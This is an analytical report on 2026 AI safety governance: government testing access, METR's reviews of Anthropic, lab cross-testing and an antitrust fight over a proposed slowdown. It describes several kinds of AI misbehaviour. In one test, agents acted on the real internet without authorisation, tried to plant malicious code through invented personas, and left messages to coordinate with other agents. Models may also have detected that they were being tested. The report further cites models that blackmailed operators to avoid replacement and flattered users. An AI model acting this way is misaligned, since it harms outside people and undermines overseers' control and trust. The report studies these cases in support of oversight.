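AISI had begun to lose access to American models before the White House's request became public in September 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations and had not given it to AISI for testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

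On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let American agencies test models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this the second blow to AISI that month. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story on 25 September.

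AISI continued to publish. On 28 September it released a study of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaves in simulations, although it may have run those tests earlier. Meanwhile, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington. On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reversal came during a wider change of policy. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

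The White House understandably wanted to secure American systems first, and each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. But American agencies could repair their systems while AISI ran its tests, and AISI might find a weakness they had missed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI does little to protect it.

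Voluntary access depends on the developer and, in practice, on the developer's government. If each were 90 percent likely to allow it in any given year, and their decisions were unrelated, AISI would have access in 81 percent of years but only a 35 percent chance of five uninterrupted years. A British law could compel companies that do business in Britain to share their models, but it would not bind the White House, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might decide not to sell the model in Britain.

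The reversal is some evidence that cooperation can survive a political disturbance. Britain had no legal right to the models, yet it regained access after 17 days, probably because the US government also values the relationship. But nobody can count on this happening again, and 17 days can be most of the time testers get before a launch. AISI can download open-weight models without permission, so its access to some Chinese models is more secure than its access to the leading American ones.

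On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will share information about frontier models, using intelligence channels for sensitive reports. They will also work on compatible standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. AISI made agreements with Australia and Germany earlier in the year. These partners can contribute staff, ideas and perhaps political support, but none can give AISI access to an unreleased American model.

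### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators such as METR also check developers' claims, and developers have tested each other's models. In a report on its own models published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. It had rated the same risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

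METR examined this rating without a government or another evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

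METR had much more access for its next two publications, which came out in November. They concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

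This time readers could check less of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that was most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. More access probably improved METR's judgement, but it left outsiders more dependent on METR being right. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator working separately with the same access could show how much the conclusion depends on who reads the evidence.

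METR's reviews judged whether a company's argument supported its conclusion, whereas CAISI and AISI attacked products in 2025 and found flaws that a developer could repair. Neither kind of work can replace the other. METR's reviews show that a lone evaluator can publicly criticise a company it depends on for access, at least when the company allows the criticism.

### When a test reached real people

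AISI discovered in July 2026 that testing can itself be dangerous. It was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents based on seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, directed at real people and organisations.

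Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. At least one of these actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

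In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases only the alertness of individual people prevented it.

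AISI blames some of its own choices. It set up some tasks wrongly, so the agents believed they could not succeed by permitted means, and it had no live monitoring designed for these tests. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the conditions were unlike those of their ordinary products, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). That reassures their customers, but every institute that measures a model's full hacking ability needs somewhat similar conditions.

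The danger therefore grows with the number of places that run such tests. Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident every year. With one site for each of the network's ten members, the chance of at least one incident a year would be 40 percent. If every site learned enough from AISI's mistakes to lower its risk to 2 percent, that chance would fall to 18 percent. Institutes can gain a lot from sharing lessons about safety, even if they share nothing else. They could also run the most dangerous tests at one well-protected site and interpret the results separately.

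A partner might not have prevented the incident. AISI says its choice of settings was common in the field, so another institute could easily have made the same mistake. Anthropic had a similar problem in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a hacking test and Anthropic at first missed it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident and three others like it. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation, and a configuration error then connected it to the internet.

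Preparing for an outside review by METR helped Anthropic find the January case. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but that search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had not yet examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

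AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which both found to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the question is whether Anthropic's training had improved or the newer models had detected that they were being tested. Better training would mean the danger is shrinking, but if the models detected the tests, the tests have become less reliable and the danger may be unchanged. A joint report might have hidden this disagreement behind vague wording.

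AISI plans to have METR review its incident as well. METR would then be reviewing both a leading developer and the government institute that tests that developer's models. METR may be the best choice for each job, but any blind spot it has would affect both reviews.

### Records that would allow a comparison

These cases don't show that joint testing finds more weaknesses than separate testing, or gets developers to repair them faster, because there is no comparison group. OpenAI had no similar product that only one institute tested, and CAISI and AISI did not also write separate verdicts on Kimi K3. The AISI incident also doesn't show that testing alone is more dangerous than testing with a partner, because nobody has counted the incidents under each arrangement.

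The institutes could learn a good deal by keeping the same records. For each weakness, they would note who found it and when, whether the other institute also found it, how serious it was on a common scale, and when the developer fixed it. They would also record each institute's staff time and access. They could publish the totals without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The overlap between two institutes' lists of weaknesses can help estimate how many both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose AISI finds 12 weaknesses in a filter and CAISI finds 10, with 6 on both lists. AISI found 6 of CAISI's 10, so it seems to find about 60 percent of all weaknesses. If its 12 are 60 percent of the total, there are about 20. The institutes have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If only 2 weaknesses were on both lists, the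 same method would give a total of about 60, with about 40 still to find.

This works only if the institutes search separately and don't exchange findings until both have finished. If they use similar methods, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low. Anthropic could have made this calculation in 2025 if both institutes had separately searched the same version of its filters and Anthropic had kept their reports apart.

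Comparing joint with separate testing would take a long time, even if the institutes chose at random which models to test together. Suppose developers repair 60 percent of weaknesses within a month after separate tests and 80 percent after joint ones. The institutes would need about 80 weaknesses from each arrangement to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With a dozen weaknesses per model, they would have to test about seven models jointly and seven separately. They would probably need more, because a developer that is slow to repair one weakness in a model is likely to be slow with the others.

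## When competing developers set safety rules together

Developers can also cooperate, but they give up more by doing so than testing institutes do because they compete for the same customers. Each developer now mostly follows its own safety policy, which it can loosen when a rival gets ahead. If several developers followed the same rules, none would lose customers to the others by being careful, but customers would lose some of the benefits of competition.

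### Why rivals may test too little

Companies ordinarily have reason to be careful because customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weak in AI, because customers can't judge a model's safety, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and lawmakers know less than the companies do. A developer that tests for two extra months pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. If the first company to release a model also keeps most of the customers, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

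Five factors make cooperation more likely in this situation: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. They fit into one formula. Let p be the chance, in a developer's view, that its rival will be careful. The developer gets R if both are careful, S if it alone is careful, T if it alone rushes, and P if both rush. Being careful is the better choice if

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

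High trust means a high p, shared upside means a high R, low exposure means a high S, low advantage means a low T, and shared downside means a low P. If T is 5 and R is 3, as in the earlier example of two countries, the left side is negative and no amount of trust is enough to justify being careful in a single round. Suppose T falls to 2, while R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. The developer should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. Raising R by 1, lowering T by 1, raising S by a half and lowering P by a half would each reduce that threshold to 33 percent.

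Trust is easier if outsiders can check what a company does. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The main benefit developers would share is more time for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of this work before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

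Low exposure means that a company loses little by being careful alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, those companies became much more interested in the practice. A company also gains less by rushing if its product may be taken off sale. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Shared downside means that a disaster at one company could bring new restrictions on all of them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

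Amodei calls the effect of the recruits a "race to the top", and it is an argument for letting each company set its own policy. Companies can copy good practices from each other without an agreement, and a company with a better idea doesn't have to persuade its rivals first. The promise about evaluators spread this way within a day. But this works only if recruits and customers can see the practice and it isn't too expensive. They can't easily see that a company spent another month looking for dangerous skills, and the company may lose a lot of business by doing so. A joint rule is more useful for that kind of caution.

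Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They think companies focus too much on gaining more than their rivals and too little on whether they gain at all. This advice helps only where the beliefs are wrong. If a lead in AI could become permanent, a company has good reason to care about its position. The five factors also predict only whether companies will cooperate, not whether the public will benefit, since companies that trust each other and share profits can also cooperate to fix prices.

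### What developers have done together so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying capabilities. If one member discovers a prompt that gets past its filters against biological weapons, the same prompt may work on other companies' models, so a quick warning lets all six block it. Sending the warning gives away very little, since knowing how to defeat a filter doesn't help a rival build a better model.

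The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't count the warnings or the repairs that followed. It is also shallow, in the sense Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties, because no member has to hold back a product when a warning is shared.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. Most models from both companies flattered users too readily. In extreme invented scenarios, every model Anthropic tested sometimes tried to blackmail its operator to avoid being replaced.

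OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but weaker than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes. Neither company can call its own model safer overall based on these results, because a model that refuses most questions is reliable but not very useful.

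A rival is in some ways a good examiner, because it has the skills and computers to do the job and no wish to flatter the company it examines. It might exaggerate the other's faults, but each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have discouraged this. Each also used tests it had developed itself, so the two were less likely to share a blind spot. The main limit was that the companies tested models already on sale, so the exercise could not delay a release. Neither had promised to fix the problems the other found.

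In December 2026 the same two companies issued a joint statement on cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

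The two companies discovered the weaknesses independently and then coordinated their response, which seems the right order. Two separate discoveries are stronger evidence than a single one would be that other people could find the weaknesses too. Secrecy, however, protects the public only until a third developer makes the same discovery, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

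They add, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. People who oppose slowing AI in general make nearly the same argument. But the two fields differ if finding an encryption flaw early gives defenders time to replace the encryption, while building a more powerful model early gives nobody extra time to learn how to control it.

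### The campaign to slow down together

A developer loses very little business by sharing warnings and tests, but it could lose a lot by slowing down. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code.

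On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported the first signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. According to SmarterX, the signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

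The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the ability to slow AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI was just as careful, saying in a company statement that it expected the world to need a slower pace "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

By 12 September Amodei wanted to start a slowdown, for two reasons he gave in his essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were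 so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of powerful ones.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step makes the second possible, since companies can't rely on a promise to slow down that nobody can check. He took the idea of permanent access from banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies would keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe, and evaluators would have to confirm that they had.

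Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier, as Parekh recounts. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, soon disclosed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

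Agreeing in principle is easy, but the companies had strong reasons not to act on their agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Amodei's second essay, from November, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers impossible to achieve and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

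### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10 percent at one that earns $100 million. Congress could meet this objection by applying the expensive duties only to developers of the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act already varies its duties by developer size.

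The speed limit is harder to defend against the charge. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and every developer must wait 75 days when it reaches a certain level. The leader waits first and its rival waits later, so the lead remains six months. The rule wouldn't widen the lead, but it would make it harder for a rival to catch up by taking risks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

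Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, writing that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and wondering why their leaders were asking for it. The same rule is unlikely to both ruin the big developers and protect them. In any case, a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. The charge of capture is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the thresholds and evaluators, but it doesn't show that there should be no rule.

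### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification, and judge most others by their effect on competition. Companies compete on quality as well as price. A developer may lawfully decide on its own to improve its models more slowly, but an agreement among four developers to do so reduces that competition, and a subscriber who pays $20 a month gets a worse model for the same money.

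Safety is a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to limit competition in pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

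On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, seeking an injunction and triple damages (Buist v. Anthropic). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the slowdown agreement in public. They don't claim the companies' safety fears are fake.

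Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead shows intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would learn not to ask whether their plans were legal.

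The suit's weak point is that supporting a slowdown is not obviously the same as agreeing to one. None of the statements quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) mentions a speed, a date or a penalty. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption. American law generally protects rivals that lobby together, even for a rule that would limit competition. So developers take much less risk by asking for a legal limit on the pace of development than by agreeing on one privately.

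The request for a waiver has found few supporters. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An American waiver also would not cover Europe, where Constantin notes that there is nobody to ask for one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most of them opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another preferred guidance because an agency can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law. A third wanted regulation instead, and thought the developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.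 The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a handful of answers, so they are more useful for their reasoning than as a survey of the profession.

Guidance would probably be enough for most of what developers have done so far. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But even when the Justice Department reviews a plan and says it does not intend to object, customers can still sue, as the four subscribers did, so developers would want statutory protection for a slowdown. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Makers and distributors of medical supplies used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is much less certain that the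 defence could cover an AI slowdown, since the Act's purpose is to help companies produce more.

### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown could take the form of a private agreement, an agreement that the government supervises, or a legal duty on every developer. A developer that stays outside can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the members develop AI at half their usual speed, and an outsider six months behind them continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after 12 months. By then the members have made six months' progress, so the slowdown has delayed that level of AI by six months. A stricter slowdown wouldn't delay it further, because the outsider would reach that level on the same date. The longest delay an agreement can achieve is therefore the time by which the nearest outsider trails its members.

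The table compares the three forms, assuming the nearest outsider at home is one month behind and the nearest one abroad is six months behind.

| | Private agreement | Supervised agreement | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign | Companies that sign | Every developer that works or sells in the country |
| If a company wants to leave | It leaves, and the others probably follow | The government can withdraw contracts or legal protection | It must give up the market |
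| Antitrust risk of a slowdown | High | Low, if a statute protects it | Very low |
| Time to set up | Weeks | Months | Probably years |
| Longest delay gained | 1 month | 1 month, or 6 if every domestic developer joins | 6 months |

AISI found that Chinese models lag by four to seven months in hacking skills. If that lag is typical, even a perfect American law would gain about half a year, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a wider gap. Amodei wants both, since he supports talks with China and continued restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

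This limit assumes that outsiders make progress on their own. If they learn largely by copying the leaders' models, slower leaders will slow them down too. According to Willison, Amodei complains of such copying on an industrial scale, which suggests that a slowdown could gain somewhat more time than the present gap. But investors and researchers might move to the developers that continued at full speed, which would close the gap sooner.

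A developer that stays out does less damage to an agreement about accidents. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance a year of seriously losing control of its agents. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is 9.6 percent. If four of them adopt joint precautions that halve their own risk and the fifth does nothing, the chance still falls to 5.9 percent. A private agreement on precautions is therefore worth having, unless an accident at the fifth developer would be far worse than one at the others.

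A supervised agreement is a reasonable temporary measure, because the government can approve one before Congress finishes a law. It needs an end date, or the members may want to keep an arrangement that spares them from competing, and the officials who supervise it may come to favor them. A legal duty is the best of the three options for anything that costs a developer a lot of business, because a company can't opt out to win customers. Foreign developers could still publish their model weights, and no agreement among American companies, private or supervised, can stop them.
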